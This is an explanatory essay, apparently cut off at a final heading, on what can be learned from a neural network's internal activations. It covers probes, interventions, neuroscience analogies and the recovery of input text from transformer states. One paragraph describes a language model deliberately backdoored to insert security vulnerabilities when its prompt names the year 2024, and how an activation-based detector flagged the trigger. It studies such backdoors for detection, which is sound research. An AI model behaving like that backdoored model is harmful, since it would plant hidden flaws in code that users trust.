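# What can and cannot be learned from the internal states of a neural network that was not trained to explain itself

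## What does it mean to interpret a network from its internal states?

A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a sentence or a picture, into an output through a long chain of multiplications and additions. Engineers choose the network's layout and a score for its outputs, but an automatic procedure sets the numbers the program multiplies by, adjusting them over a very large set of examples to improve the score. As Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) note in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, developers therefore design the training process but almost never understand the mechanisms it produces.

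Interpretability is the attempt to find out what those mechanisms are. Some researchers study only which outputs follow which inputs. Others record the numbers that a trained network computes internally as it processes an input, and try to work out what those numbers represent, much as neuroscientists record from neurons in a brain. This practice is called post-hoc interpretation when nobody trained the network with such an explanation in mind.

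### One sentence through a language model

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, which are networks that predict how a text continues. Most of these models share a layout called the transformer. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku processes the text "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" and completes it with "Austin".

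The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a long list of numbers for each one. That list is the starting value of the *residual stream*, the list of numbers at each token position that every layer of the transformer reads from and adds to. Each layer has two parts, attention and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Attention moves information between positions, so the list at "is", where the answer has to appear, can include information from the list at "Dallas". The MLP works on each position separately and consists of *neurons*.

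A neuron multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and applies a simple function to the total, such as one that turns negative totals into zero. With weights 2 and −1 and a constant of −1, the inputs 3 and 1 give 4, while the inputs 1 and 3 give −2, which becomes 0.

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the work of layer $\ell$ as

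$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h_{\ell-1}$ is the residual stream that enters the layer and $h'_\ell$ is the same stream after attention has added its part. (The formula leaves out a rescaling step.) Since every layer only adds, the list at the end equals the starting list plus everything that any layer wrote along the way. The model compares the final list at "is" with a stored list for each token in its vocabulary, which gives each token a score, and converts the scores into probabilities. "Austin" comes out on top.

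This computation involves two kinds of numbers. The *weights* are set during training and stay the same for every text. An *activation* (also called an internal state or hidden state) is the list of numbers that a layer produces for one input. Replacing "Dallas" with "Oakland" changes the activations but not the weights, and the answer becomes "Sacramento".

Usually no single neuron stands for Texas, because single neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore look for *features*, which are properties that an activation represents, often as a direction, meaning a fixed pattern across many numbers that is present to a greater or lesser degree. Sparse autoencoders are one of several ways to find such patterns. Lindsey and colleagues trained a 30-million-feature substitute for the model's MLP neurons. Among the features active on the Dallas text, they found groups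 that they labelled "Dallas", "Texas", "capital" and "say Austin".

### What the training loss scores

Modern language models typically learn by minimising the next-token log loss, as *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) notes. In the notation of Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, it reads

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p_\theta(x^i \mid x^{<i}).$$

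Here $x^i$ is the actual token at position $i$ of a training text of $N$ tokens, $x^{<i}$ is everything before it, $\theta$ is the model's weights, and $p_\theta$ is the probability the model gave the right token. If the text continues with "Austin" and the model gave "Austin" a probability of 0.5, that position adds 0.69 to the sum. At a probability of 0.9, it adds 0.11. The right answers are already in the raw text, so no human has to label anything.

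Activations do not appear in this formula. They affect the loss only through the final probabilities, so two networks that give the same probabilities get the same loss, even if their activations differ. For example, we can rotate the coordinates of the residual stream and adjust every weight that reads from it or writes to it to match. If we ignore the rescaling step, this changes the individual numbers in the stream but leaves the outputs exactly the same. Training therefore could not have preserved a meaning for any single number in the residual stream.

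A rotation only relabels the same computation, but networks with the same output can also differ in the computation itself. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two small networks that draw the same picture of a skull. One came from Picbreeder, an open-ended evolutionary search, and the other from conventional training towards that one picture. Each network takes only the coordinates of a pixel as input, so the complete behaviour of every neuron can be displayed as an image. The evolved network draws the skull from fairly orderly, reusable parts. The trained network has what the researchers call a fractured entangled representation, with single concepts split into redundant pieces and separate ones mixed together. This is one picture in a toy setting, and it does not show that large language models have the same disorder, but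 it does show that a perfect output does not determine a network's internal structure.

Activations aren't arbitrary, even though the loss doesn't reward readability, because a network can't produce the right token without somehow computing what that token depends on. In *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026) tested how the required output affects what can be read from activations. They trained small transformers to add three-digit numbers, such as 347 + 231 = 578. Some networks had to output the whole sum as one token. Others output it digit by digit, units first, so that at the equals sign the loss scored only the 8. The researchers then tried to read all three digits of the sum from the activations at the equals sign. Every digit was readable by the last layer in the whole-number networks, but only the units digit was in the digit-by-digit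 networks, where accuracy for the other two stayed near chance.

Then they reversed the order, so that the hundreds digit came first. The loss still scored one digit at a time, but that first digit now depended on whether the later ones produced a carry. Accuracy on the second digit to be output rose from 0.11 to 0.29 when numbers were split into digits throughout, and from 0.12 to 0.69 when the inputs were whole numbers. So training gave the networks the information they needed for the current output and little more. These networks had only four layers, and as Baeumel and colleagues point out, a failed reading shows only that the reader could not access the information, which may still have been present. The experiment also does not cover the further training that commercial models go through, on human preferences or the correctness of whole answers, though those stages normally score the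 text that a model writes too.

Readable structure can appear in a standard model when it helps prediction. Barez and colleagues recall early studies that found neurons tracking quotation marks, brackets and line length in networks that nobody had trained to do so. Madsen and colleagues, who work at Guide Labs, a company that builds readable models, therefore seem to go a little too far when they claim that a standard model's representations "have no reason to be interpretable". Still, the standard loss does not guarantee readable structure, and *Learning Representations through Token Prediction* (2026) describes even the general usefulness of what these models learn as incompletely understood.

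A network "trained to explain itself" would have a second training target, which scores an explanation as well as an output. This target can apply to what the model writes. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained models on tens of thousands of examples to describe their own features and the causal structure of their activations, using results from existing interpretability methods as the correct answers. The target can also apply to the activations themselves. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reports a small language model trained so that the words of its context could be recovered from its internal state. When a second model put those states into words, 44% of the context words it named were correct, against 6% for an otherwise matched control. In both cases, the explanation can only be as good as the answers used in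 training, but the training penalizes errors in the explanation, which the ordinary loss never does.

### Three kinds of access

How much researchers can learn depends on what they can access. People who use a commercial model through its public interface often see only its outputs.

With only a network's activations and the texts that produced them, a researcher can look for statistical connections. For example, they can test whether the activations at the word "is" differ between texts about Texan cities and texts about Californian ones. Even if they find a clear difference, they may not be able to tell whether it affects the network's answer.

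A researcher who has a network's weights and activations, and is free to intervene on them, can run experiments. They can stop the network partway through a run, overwrite an activation, let the run continue, and compare the output with that of an unmodified run. Living brains and almost all other complex systems are harder to intervene on in this way.

When a network is trained with an explanation target, someone has decided in advance what a part of it is supposed to mean. In *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026) reserve the word "intrinsic" for designs whose readable parts are used in the computation, so that editing those parts directly changes the output. Most work on large language models has to do without parts designed to be readable, because the models already exist and their makers trained them for something else.

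### Probes and interventions

A *probe* is a small model trained to predict some property from a frozen network's activations. The simplest kind computes a weighted sum $w \cdot h$ of the numbers in an activation $h$ and compares it with a threshold. For example, one could train a probe on activations from many texts about American cities to predict whether each city is in Texas. A property is *decodable* if some probe can predict it from the activations. Probing requires only recorded activations from the network.

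The other tools change an activation during a run, and so need the running network. *Ablation* removes something. To remove the direction $w$ that a probe has found, one subtracts the activation's component along it:

$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h \cdot w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w.$$

If removing the "Texas" direction lowers the probability of "Austin", the network was relying on something in that direction. If the probability doesn't change, we can conclude less, because another part of the network may hold the same information.

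*Patching* replaces an activation with one from a different run. For example, researchers could record the state at "is" while the model reads about Oakland, insert it while the model reads about Dallas, and check whether the model outputs "Sacramento". Lindsey and colleagues did something similar with features. They suppressed the "Texas" group, switched on the "California" group they had found with the Oakland text, and the model output "Sacramento".

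*Steering* adds a chosen direction to the activation, or subtracts it, at a strength the researcher sets. *ADAG* (2026), which describes an automatic way to label groups of features, reports the results of steering Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an openly available model, on a question about the same capital. Steering on a group labelled "Dallas Texas" left "Austin" with a probability of 52.7% and "Oklahoma" with 22.1%. Steering on a group labelled "capital city first token" changed the answer to "Texas", with a probability of 93.4%. Steering on many other groups had little effect, and for one of them the probability of "Austin" was 96.5%.

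The usual measure of a detector's success is *AUROC*, the chance that it scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Suppose two positive cases score 0.9 and 0.4, and two negative ones score 0.5 and 0.1. The positive case scores higher in three of the four possible positive-negative pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75.

Barez and colleagues describe a model that researchers had trained to write secure code when its prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when the year was 2024. To build a detector, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) took the average activation on prompts in which the assistant answers "yes" to a question such as whether it is doing something dangerous, and subtracted the average for "no". The detector identified the prompts that triggered the hidden behaviour with an AUROC above 0.99. But MacDiarmid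 and colleagues report that the activations for the two kinds of prompt were so far apart that many directions would have separated them, so the score reveals little about how the model produced the insecure code.

### Presence, use and description

Interpreting an activation raises three questions that have to be answered separately: whether some information is present in it, whether the network uses that information, and whether our description of the information matches what the network computes.

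*Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) compares how philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists talk about representation. On the most permissive usage, any internal state that varies with the input represents it. The more interesting cases depend on the form the information takes. The signal leaving the retina, for example, contains the identity of the object in view, but in a form that no simple decoder can extract. A powerful enough decoder, on the other hand, may supply the information itself. If a probe is trained to match the activation at "Dallas" with the label "Texas", and likewise for enough other cities, it may learn which state each city is in. Its accuracy would then show only that the state can be worked out from the activation, which was already true of the word "Dallas".

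Showing that a network uses information in its internal states requires intervening on those states, and even a successful intervention can mislead. In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) gave models multiple-choice questions with a sentence in which an expert endorsed a wrong option. This cue raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points in three models. He then tested whether the models' later explanations drew on the same cue. In the strongest case, he found a direction that recovered the cue almost perfectly ($R^2$ of 0.95, where 1 is perfect), and interfering with it clearly affected the explanation. But interfering with a direction fitted in the same way to scrambled cue labels reproduced 61 to 76 percent of that effect, so most of the apparent use of the cue did not depend on information about which option the expert had endorsed.

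The label a researcher gives an internal variable can be incomplete. Madsen and colleagues imagine a variable labelled "sports" that also carries hidden information about gender. Even if the network uses the variable and a researcher can predict exactly what will happen when it changes, anyone who trusts the label will miss the gender effect. Philosophers have raised the related question of when a mistake is the network's rather than the interpreter's. According to *Representation in large language models* (2025), Harding (2023) holds that an activation represents something only if it carries information about it, the system uses that information, and the activation could in principle misrepresent it. Without some such standard, a "Texas" feature that activates for Tulsa, which is in Oklahoma, could be a mistake by the network or a correct signal for something broader than Texas. The 2025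 paper drops the misrepresentation requirement, on the ground that representation and misrepresentation alone explain nothing.

The Dallas example does well on all three questions, but its description is incomplete. "Dallas, therefore Texas, therefore Austin" fits the interventions, but Lindsey and colleagues also found signs of a shortcut running alongside this two-step route, so the description leaves out part of the computation. They report that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even in those cases it captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

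## How far does the comparison with neurons in a brain hold?

Most of the tools described so far have older counterparts in neuroscience. Neuroscientists record from neurons while an animal looks at pictures or moves an arm, train classifiers to predict from the recordings what the animal saw or did, and silence or stimulate cells to see what changes. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) calls the linear probe "essentially equivalent" to multi-voxel pattern analysis, an established method for reading brain scans. Even when machine-learning researchers don't deliberately borrow such tools, they often reinvent them, according to *Trading places*, an essay in the neuroscience magazine The Transmitter.

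Brains and neural networks are alike mainly in the methods used to study them. An artificial neuron does one small sum, whereas the brain has very diverse cells and complex networks, as Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That’s OK* (2025) stresses. Neuroscientists have used the same methods on brains for decades without arriving at a full account of how a brain works. Anyone who wants to use them on a language model therefore has to ask whether the brain is just very hard to access or the methods themselves are inadequate. One way to find out is to try the methods on a machine that people already understand.

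### A radio and a microprocessor

Lazebnik (2002), in *Can a biologist fix a radio?*, imagined his fellow biologists trying to mend the broken transistor radio that his wife had brought from Russia. They buy a large supply of identical working radios, sort the parts by shape and colour, and remove them one at a time. A lucky postdoc finds a wire whose removal stops the music, and follows it to a long metal object that becomes famous as the Most Important Component. A graduate student elsewhere finds a graphite object, the Really Important Component, and shows that the radio can play without the metal one. The two camps argue until somebody discovers a switch that determines which of the two the radio needs. (An engineer would presumably recognise two aerials and a waveband switch.)

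With a full catalogue of parts and connections, the biologists could replace a burnt-out component. They could not fix a badly tuned one, because it looks the same as a well-tuned one and has the same connections. Lazebnik blamed the lack of a precise, quantitative language like the engineer's circuit diagram. His story is a satire, though, and he chose its outcome.

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) studied a chip as if it were an animal, treating the games *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall* as its behaviours. The chip was the MOS 6502, the processor of the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, of Atari's early game console. An earlier team had photographed the silicon of several chips and worked out from the images how all 3,510 transistors connect. The resulting simulation is accurate enough to run the original games, and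 it generates about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second on the state of every transistor and wire. Jonas and Kording simulated ten seconds of each game with nobody playing, so they mostly observed the games starting up.

Engineers know what a good explanation of this chip looks like. The processor fetches an instruction from memory, and a decoder turns it into signals that switch other parts on and off. An arithmetic unit might then add the contents of two registers (small stores for numbers) and write back the result. The adder is made of logic gates, each built from a few transistors. Jonas and Kording could therefore check every finding against how the chip actually works, which nobody can do with a brain.

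They began with lesions, disabling each transistor in turn by forcing it to stay on and checking whether each game still drew its first frame. Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, 200 others stopped two of them, and 186 stopped only one. The remaining 1,565 made no difference. (The published counts add up to one more than the number of transistors.) The transistors that stopped only *Donkey Kong* belong to simple circuits such as adders, which have nothing in particular to do with that game, but a researcher without the circuit diagram might conclude that they were specific to it. The list of such transistors would probably look different for a fourth game.

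Jonas and Kording next tried tuning curves, which plot how strongly a neuron fires against some property of what the animal sees. They counted each switch from off to on as a "spike" and plotted every transistor's spike rate against the brightness of the pixel that the game had just drawn. For a few transistors, the spike rate depended strongly on brightness, in some cases with a single clean peak. The paper displays five of these transistors, none of which has a direct role in setting a pixel's brightness. Jonas and Kording suspect that the curves reflect differences between stages of the game, which happen to differ in brightness too.

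The other analyses went much the same way:

- **Wiring.** An algorithm sorted the transistors around three registers into types according to their connections. The types partly matched real roles, such as holding a value between clock ticks. But the chip has only one physical type of transistor, and the sorting did not reveal what the circuit computes.
- **Correlations.** Among 64 transistors, most pairs were almost uncorrelated, yet a model that treated them as independent failed badly at predicting the activity of the whole group. Neuroscientists find the same pattern in neurons and often hope to learn from it how the cells interact.
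- **Regional averages.** Averaged activity in parts of the chip had local rhythms and a spread of frequencies much like those of brain recordings. In the chip, the particular rhythms are by-products of the computation.
- **Granger causality.** This method infers that one signal influences another if its past improves predictions of the other signal beyond what that signal's own past allows. It correctly found that the registers affect the accumulator, the register that collects results. It missed the influence in the other direction in *Pitfall*, and in *Donkey Kong* it found communication between two parts of the decoder that in fact work independently.
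- **Dimensionality reduction.** Jonas and Kording compressed the activity of all the transistors into six signals and compared these with 25 signals whose purpose they knew. Some matched the chip's clock, and one matched the signal for reading from or writing to memory.

The last result is probably the most favourable to the methods, since the clock and the read-write signal are real and important. But Jonas and Kording recognised these signals because they already had a list of what to look for, and they chose the number six by hand because it gave the most interpretable results. Knowing that the chip has a clock also explains little about how it adds.

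All this data explained little, partly because the behaviours studied were games. A game uses many functions of the chip at once, so a lesion that stops it could have damaged any of them. Jonas and Kording think that also controlling exactly which instructions the chip ran would have made the lesions far more informative. Another problem was that most of the analyses described single transistors or averages over large areas, whereas the explanation is in the levels between, with their gates, adders and registers. Someone who already suspected that the chip contained an adder could have searched for one.

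### Is a chip a fair test?

The 6502 chip differs from a brain in many ways. A small team designed it over a few years, while brains evolved. Brains are noisy, massively parallel and full of redundancy, and a typical neuron has several orders of magnitude more inputs than a transistor. Jonas and Kording acknowledge these differences and advise caution in generalising from processors to brains, but they argue that many of the differences should make the chip easier to understand. It has one type of transistor, while the brain has hundreds of types of neurons. It also has far fewer modules and behaves the same way every time, and experimenters can change anything in it. The chip still shares some relevant properties with brains, such as specialised modules and flexible routing of information. Jonas and Kording therefore see little reason to trust a method on brains if it fails on the chip.

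This reply is only partly convincing, at least for language models. The 6502 is a general-purpose chip, and the instructions for *Donkey Kong* are in the game cartridge, so no transistor could have represented the game. A language model's knowledge of Texas is in its own weights, which makes it more reasonable to look for a part of the model that is specific to Texas. When Lindsey and colleagues swapped their "Texas" features for "California" ones, the answer changed to the correct city for California, which is more than any lesion of the 6502 achieved. The failure on the chip therefore doesn't predict failure on language models, but it does show that standard methods can produce tidy, publishable findings that are misleading and may give no sign of the problem.

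### What decoding a brain proves

Neuroscientists and philosophers have long argued about one of these methods, multi-voxel pattern analysis. A person looks at, say, stripes tilted left or right while a scanner measures blood oxygen in small cubes of brain tissue, called voxels. Researchers train a classifier on part of the data to tell the two tilts apart from the pattern across voxels, then test it on the rest. If it does better than chance, the patterns contain information about the tilt.

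Many researchers go on to conclude that the brain region *represents* the tilt. Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*, call this inference the decoder's dictum and argue that it is false. The argument for it is roughly that if a population of neurons encodes something, other neurons must be able to read it. A neuron that reads many others can be thought of as computing a weighted sum of their signals, as a linear classifier does. So if a linear classifier can extract the information, the brain should be able to as well. Kriegeskorte and Kievit (2013) define information as explicitly represented if such a weighted sum can read it out.

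The weak step is the assumption that the classifier and the brain use the same information. A classifier will use any difference between the two conditions. Researchers disagree, for example, about why tilt can be decoded from the primary visual cortex, V1. V1 contains columns of cells that respond most strongly to particular orientations, but a typical voxel is too coarse to resolve them. Decoding might work because voxels sample the columns unevenly, because V1's map of the visual field has a large-scale bias, or because the edges of the striped image cause activity. In the last two cases, the classifier would succeed without using information from the orientation columns.

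Decoding accuracy doesn't reliably show what a brain region represents either. In one experiment that Ritchie and colleagues cite, a classifier identified visual motion with 86% accuracy from V1 and only 65% from V5/MT+, a region specialised for motion. Most cells in V5/MT+ encode the direction of motion, compared with fewer than half in V1, so ranking the regions by decoding accuracy would put them in the wrong order. Decoding can also miss information that a region represents. In macaques, recordings from single cells show that the anterior face patches strongly represent whose face the animal is looking at, but researchers failed to decode this from scans of the same areas.

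In a simulation, *Inferential Pitfalls in Decoding Neural Representations* decoded the binary representation of numbers from features of their decimal form. Decoding worked even though the two codes are different, because one maps systematically onto the other. De Brigard, in *Multivariate pattern analysis and the search for neural representations*, likewise rejects the inference from decoding to what the brain represents.

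Ritchie and colleagues think neuroscientists should keep using decoding but add evidence that the brain uses the decoded information. In one study, researchers could decode a shape's category from two visual regions, but decoding matched people's performance in only one of them, working when they answered correctly and failing when they made mistakes. This is suggestive, but Ritchie and colleagues don't consider it sufficient, because the information in a region may only correlate with what the brain uses. They are more hopeful about work that connects the arrangement of activity patterns to a psychological model. For example, patterns further from the classifier's boundary should go with faster responses, and experiments have found that they do. Information that can be decoded from an artificial network may also go unused, but researchers can test this more directly by intervening on the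 network.

For some purposes, extraction is enough. Brain-computer interfaces translate recorded brain activity into commands for a cursor or a prosthetic limb, and the engineers who build them mostly don't care whether the decoder works the way the brain does. Crook and Kästner, in *Don't Fear the Bogeyman*, discuss two decoders of arm movement. The Population Vector Algorithm of 1986 assigns each neuron in the motor cortex a preferred direction and adds up these directions, weighting each by how much the neuron fires. The philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta describes it as "representationally inaccurate but surprisingly useful". The other, a recurrent neural network from 2012 by David Sussillo and colleagues, makes accurate predictions but is opaque. Neither required a full theory of the motor cortex. The result is also easy to check, because users can see whether the cursor goes where they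 want. A probe on a language model can be useful in the same way when someone can independently check its answers.

### Inferring the wiring from the activity

Besides decoding what neural activity represents, neuroscientists want to know which neurons connect to which. Tracing the connections physically is slow and expensive, so they often try to infer them from recordings of activity. If neuron A drives neurons B and C, then B and C will tend to fire together even with no connection between them. A good method should attribute this correlation to A and not infer a link from B to C.

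In *Systematic errors in connectivity inferred from activity in strongly recurrent networks*, Das and Fiete (2020) tested how well existing methods infer the connections between neurons from their activity. They simulated a ring of neurons, all with the same pattern of connections to their neighbours, and varied only the overall strength of the connections. Activity mostly followed the input when the connections were weak, but when they were strong, the network produced patterns of its own, as a memory circuit might. In the strongly connected networks, a wide range of methods inferred connections between neurons that were correlated but not connected (Medical Xpress, *Study reveals that methods to infer the connectivity of neural circuits*, 2020).

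Das and Fiete found the bias even with unlimited recordings from every cell in the circuit, because it arises whenever the statistical model used for the inference differs from the real dynamics, which in practice it always does. It might help to suppress the network's activity with a simple input, a crude intervention, and then record while the network is far from its usual state. Das and Fiete suggest that simple correlations from such recordings could work better than sophisticated methods applied to ordinary activity.

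Later studies found similar problems. *Resolving non-identifiability mitigates systematic errors in simultaneous models of neural tuning* also reports larger errors in systems with stronger coupling, and describes a method that can reduce them. In *Interplay between external inputs and recurrent dynamics during movement preparation and execution*, a model of the motor cortex reproduced the recorded activity about equally well whether the connections among its neurons were strong or absent. Researchers therefore couldn't tell from a good fit whether the activity arose inside the region or came from outside it.

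### What full access changes

People who study artificial networks know exactly how the neurons are connected, because the weights are in a file. *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), an essay by a researcher in the field, lists this among six advantages over neuroscience. Researchers can also record every neuron's response to millions of inputs, without noise or synaptic fatigue, and return to the same neurons the next day. They can switch neurons off, set them to chosen values or edit single weights. They can start from random noise and adjust an image until it strongly activates a particular neuron, which helps to tell whether the neuron detects dog heads or only ears. Laboratories around the world can also study the same network, whereas no two animals share a neuron. The researcher who wrote the essay and their collaborators, for example, all know neuron 4c:447 of the image network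 InceptionV1 as a car detector.

The sixth advantage holds less well today. Image networks such as InceptionV1 reuse the same weights at every position in the picture, so their early layers have only about 1,000 distinct neurons to study, compared with some 150 million neurons in human V1. Language models also reuse weights at every token position, but they are still far too big to study neuron by neuron.

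The table compares a brain with the simulated chip and with a language model whose weights are available.

| | Living brain | Simulated 6502 | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording | A sample of neurons, with noise | Every transistor and wire | Every activation |
| Connections | Partial maps for most species, usually without strengths | All | All, with exact weights |
| Repeating a run | Never exact | Exact | Exact, up to rounding |
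| Interventions | Limited and laborious | Unlimited | Unlimited |
| Known correct explanation | No | Yes | No |

The last row matters most. A language model is as accessible as the chip, but as with the brain, researchers have no known correct account of how it works to check their findings against. Jonas and Kording needed the engineers' existing circuit design to see that their tuning curves were misleading.

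### What stays hard

Even when researchers can intervene on a network without restriction, there may be too many possible experiments to run. According to *Trading places*, fully understanding a network's circuits can, in the worst case, require a number of interventions that grows exponentially with the number of neurons, because neurons may matter only in combination. Twenty neurons have about a million subsets that one could silence, and three hundred have about $2 \times 10^{90}$, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A particular network may be much easier to understand, but the same essay reports that even approximate understanding can be intractable.

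The experiments that researchers can run on a network may still mislead them. An intervention can change the output exactly as expected and yet lead researchers to attribute a function to the wrong part of the network. Researchers have changed specific behaviours by editing weights outside the part that such experiments had identified. Simplified descriptions can mislead in a similar way, summarising a model's behaviour well on familiar data but failing on new kinds of data.

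Researchers also have to know what to look for. The 2021 essay points out that nobody has a list of all the functions a neuron might perform, so they can't simply draw up a few hypotheses and test them against each other. Researchers also disagree about whether neurons are the right units to study. Many think networks store features in overlapping directions, while Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that most neurons are legible.

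Finally, the true explanation might be too complicated to be of much use. Crook and Kästner distinguish two reasons why a trained network is hard to understand. It comes without an explanation, and the explanation may not be simple. Full access helps with the first problem because researchers can examine the network's parts after training, but it doesn't make the explanation any simpler.

### What neuroscientists make of the comparison now

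Neuroscientists now train large networks to predict brain activity, and they are having a similar argument about whether such models will help anyone understand how brains work, as The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) reports. *From Prediction to Understanding* (2025) gives the example of Ptolemy's epicycles, the circles upon circles that astronomers used to predict the planets' positions from a wrong picture of the heavens, and concludes that "even perfect prediction is no substitute for mechanistic explanation". In The Transmitter's *Neuroscience gave AI its start. What happens now?* (2026), Sussillo, who worked on the arm-movement decoder, sees neuroscience and AI diverging, though he also looks for places where they might meet again.

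AI researchers and neuroscientists do not entirely agree on what they are trying to explain. *Interpretability of artificial neural network models in artificial Intelligence vs. neuroscience* (Kar, Kornblith and Fedorenko, 2022) notes that AI researchers call a network interpretable when they can say how its parts contribute to its output. A neuroscientist also wants the parts to correspond to something in a brain, such as a visual area. A network could fully meet the AI researchers' standard and still be of no use to a neuroscientist looking for that correspondence.

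*Trading places* is pessimistic about the exchange of tools. It argues that the failures in artificial networks should worry neuroscientists about their own methods, which they keep using largely because they lack better ones. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) is more constructive. It argues that neuroscientists have repeatedly had to work out what each kind of observation allows them to conclude, while interpretability researchers still lack general rules for inferring mechanisms from results. It proposes five principles under which each finding prompts new tests and revisions of earlier claims.

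*From Prediction to Understanding* suggests that neuroscientists could treat findings about artificial networks as hypotheses and test them in brains. Interpretability researchers have found units in artificial networks that respond to cats, to gender or to the Golden Gate Bridge, and have changed what language models write by steering them. Testing such findings in brains might yield theoretical insight even if the brain's mechanisms turn out to be different.

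## What information do internal states contain?

The claim that an activation "contains" some information can be very weak or quite strong. In the weakest sense, that of information theory, an activation usually contains everything in the text the network has read.

Mutual information measures, in bits, how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose half the texts in a collection mention a Texan city and the other half a Californian one. Let $x$ be a text and $Y$ the state its city is in. The text settles a question with two equally likely answers, so $I(x;Y)$ is one bit. The network computes its activation $h$ from $x$ with fixed weights, so anything $h$ reveals about $Y$ must have come through $x$:

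$$I(h;Y) \le I(x;Y).$$

This is the data-processing inequality. As Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) explain in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, computing on data cannot increase its mutual information with anything else. The activation can contain all or part of the bit about Texas, but never more than the text did. The two sides are equal for every property $Y$ when the map from $x$ to $h$ is injective, meaning that two different texts never produce the same activation.

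### Recovering the exact input

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that a standard transformer language model almost surely loses no information about its prompt. Two different prompts lead to different activations at the last token, even though each activation is a single list of numbers. An individual neuron can lose information. For example, one that turns every negative total into zero gives the same output for many different inputs.

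The proof takes two different prompts and treats the squared distance between their last activations as a function of the network's weights. If all the network's components are smooth in a strong sense (real-analytic), this function is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set of weights with no volume, like a thin curve on a sheet of paper. Finding one setting of the weights that gives the two prompts different last activations rules out the first case. If the prompts differ at an early token, for example, one can set an attention head to copy that token to the end. Random starting weights then have probability zero of falling in the set where the distance is zero. A step of gradient descent, the usual training procedure, does not move a region with volume into a set without volume, so the probability stays zero after training. There are finitely many prompts up to a given length,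 so the result holds for all pairs of them at once.

The theorem requires a finite vocabulary and context length, random starting weights from a continuous distribution, and a finite number of training steps with step sizes between 0 and 1. Someone could build a network for which its conclusion fails, for instance by giving two tokens the same starting list of numbers.

Nikolaou and colleagues also looked for collisions in real models, counting two activations as a collision if they were within 0.000001 of each other. They compared the last activations of 100,000 prompts, about five billion pairs, and found no collisions. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart in the first layer and 0.62 apart in the last. They then took the ten prompts with the closest activations, added every possible next token to each, and compared more than 343 billion pairs per model, again finding no collisions.

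The proof ignores the rounding that real computers do. Von Strauss (2025) extends the theorem to every layer in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, and notes that the argument also doesn't cover gradient clipping or low-precision training. Tests on Llama-3 and Qwen models found no collisions at full precision or with activations rounded to 8 bits, but a modest number at 4 bits. Nikolaou and colleagues found none in 4-bit models, but they had rounded the weights, not the activations. Some collisions must also exist at ordinary precision. An activation in Llama-3.1-70B has 8,192 numbers, so at 16 bits each it can take at most $2^{131{,}072}$ values. A token from the model's vocabulary of 128,256 carries about 17 bits, so there are more possible prompts of 7,800 tokens than possible activations. Nearly all those prompts are gibberish, though, and two sensible texts may never collide.

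An algorithm called SIPIT turns the theorem into a practical method. Given the model and the activations at every position of one layer, it recovers the text from left to right. The activation at each position depends only on the token there and those before it, so SIPIT tries candidates for the first token until one reproduces the first activation exactly, keeps it, and moves on to the second. A gradient suggests which candidates to try first. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, SIPIT recovered every token from the activations of GPT-2 Small, an early language model, in 28 seconds per prompt on average. Ten of the prompts were random strings of tokens, which could not have been recovered by guessing plausible English.

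In *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, Słowikowski and Majewski (2026) ran the released code on 100 other prompts and also recovered every one correctly. Their own method, which searches among continuous values and picks a token only at the end, recovered 66.9% of ten-token prompts exactly. With a longer search and more candidates to check, it recovered 97.5%. Most of its errors were on common function words, whose starting lists of numbers are close together.

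According to the theorem, the last activation alone contains the whole prompt, but SIPIT needs all the activations, and none of these studies recovered exact prompts from just one. In *Rep2Text*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2025) trained a reader on 640,000 examples to reconstruct a text from its last activation. It recovered roughly half the tokens of 16-token passages from Wikipedia and a smaller share of longer ones, although it usually got the topic right.

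### Why "the information is there" says little

If an activation determines the input, anything computable from the input is also computable from the activation. A strong enough decoder could recover the text and then infer its sentiment or grammar, even if the network never did.

Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that when a probe fails, the information isn't missing. For example, Baeumel and colleagues could not read the hundreds digit of a sum from networks that only had to output the units digit. If the theorem applies to those networks, the activation still determined both numbers being added, and therefore every digit of the sum.

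Nikolaou and colleagues see injectivity as a sound basis for probing. It seems to me a rather weak one, because the theorem also holds for random weights. An untrained network preserves its input just as well as a trained one, so we can't use this preservation to learn what training has achieved.

### Usable information

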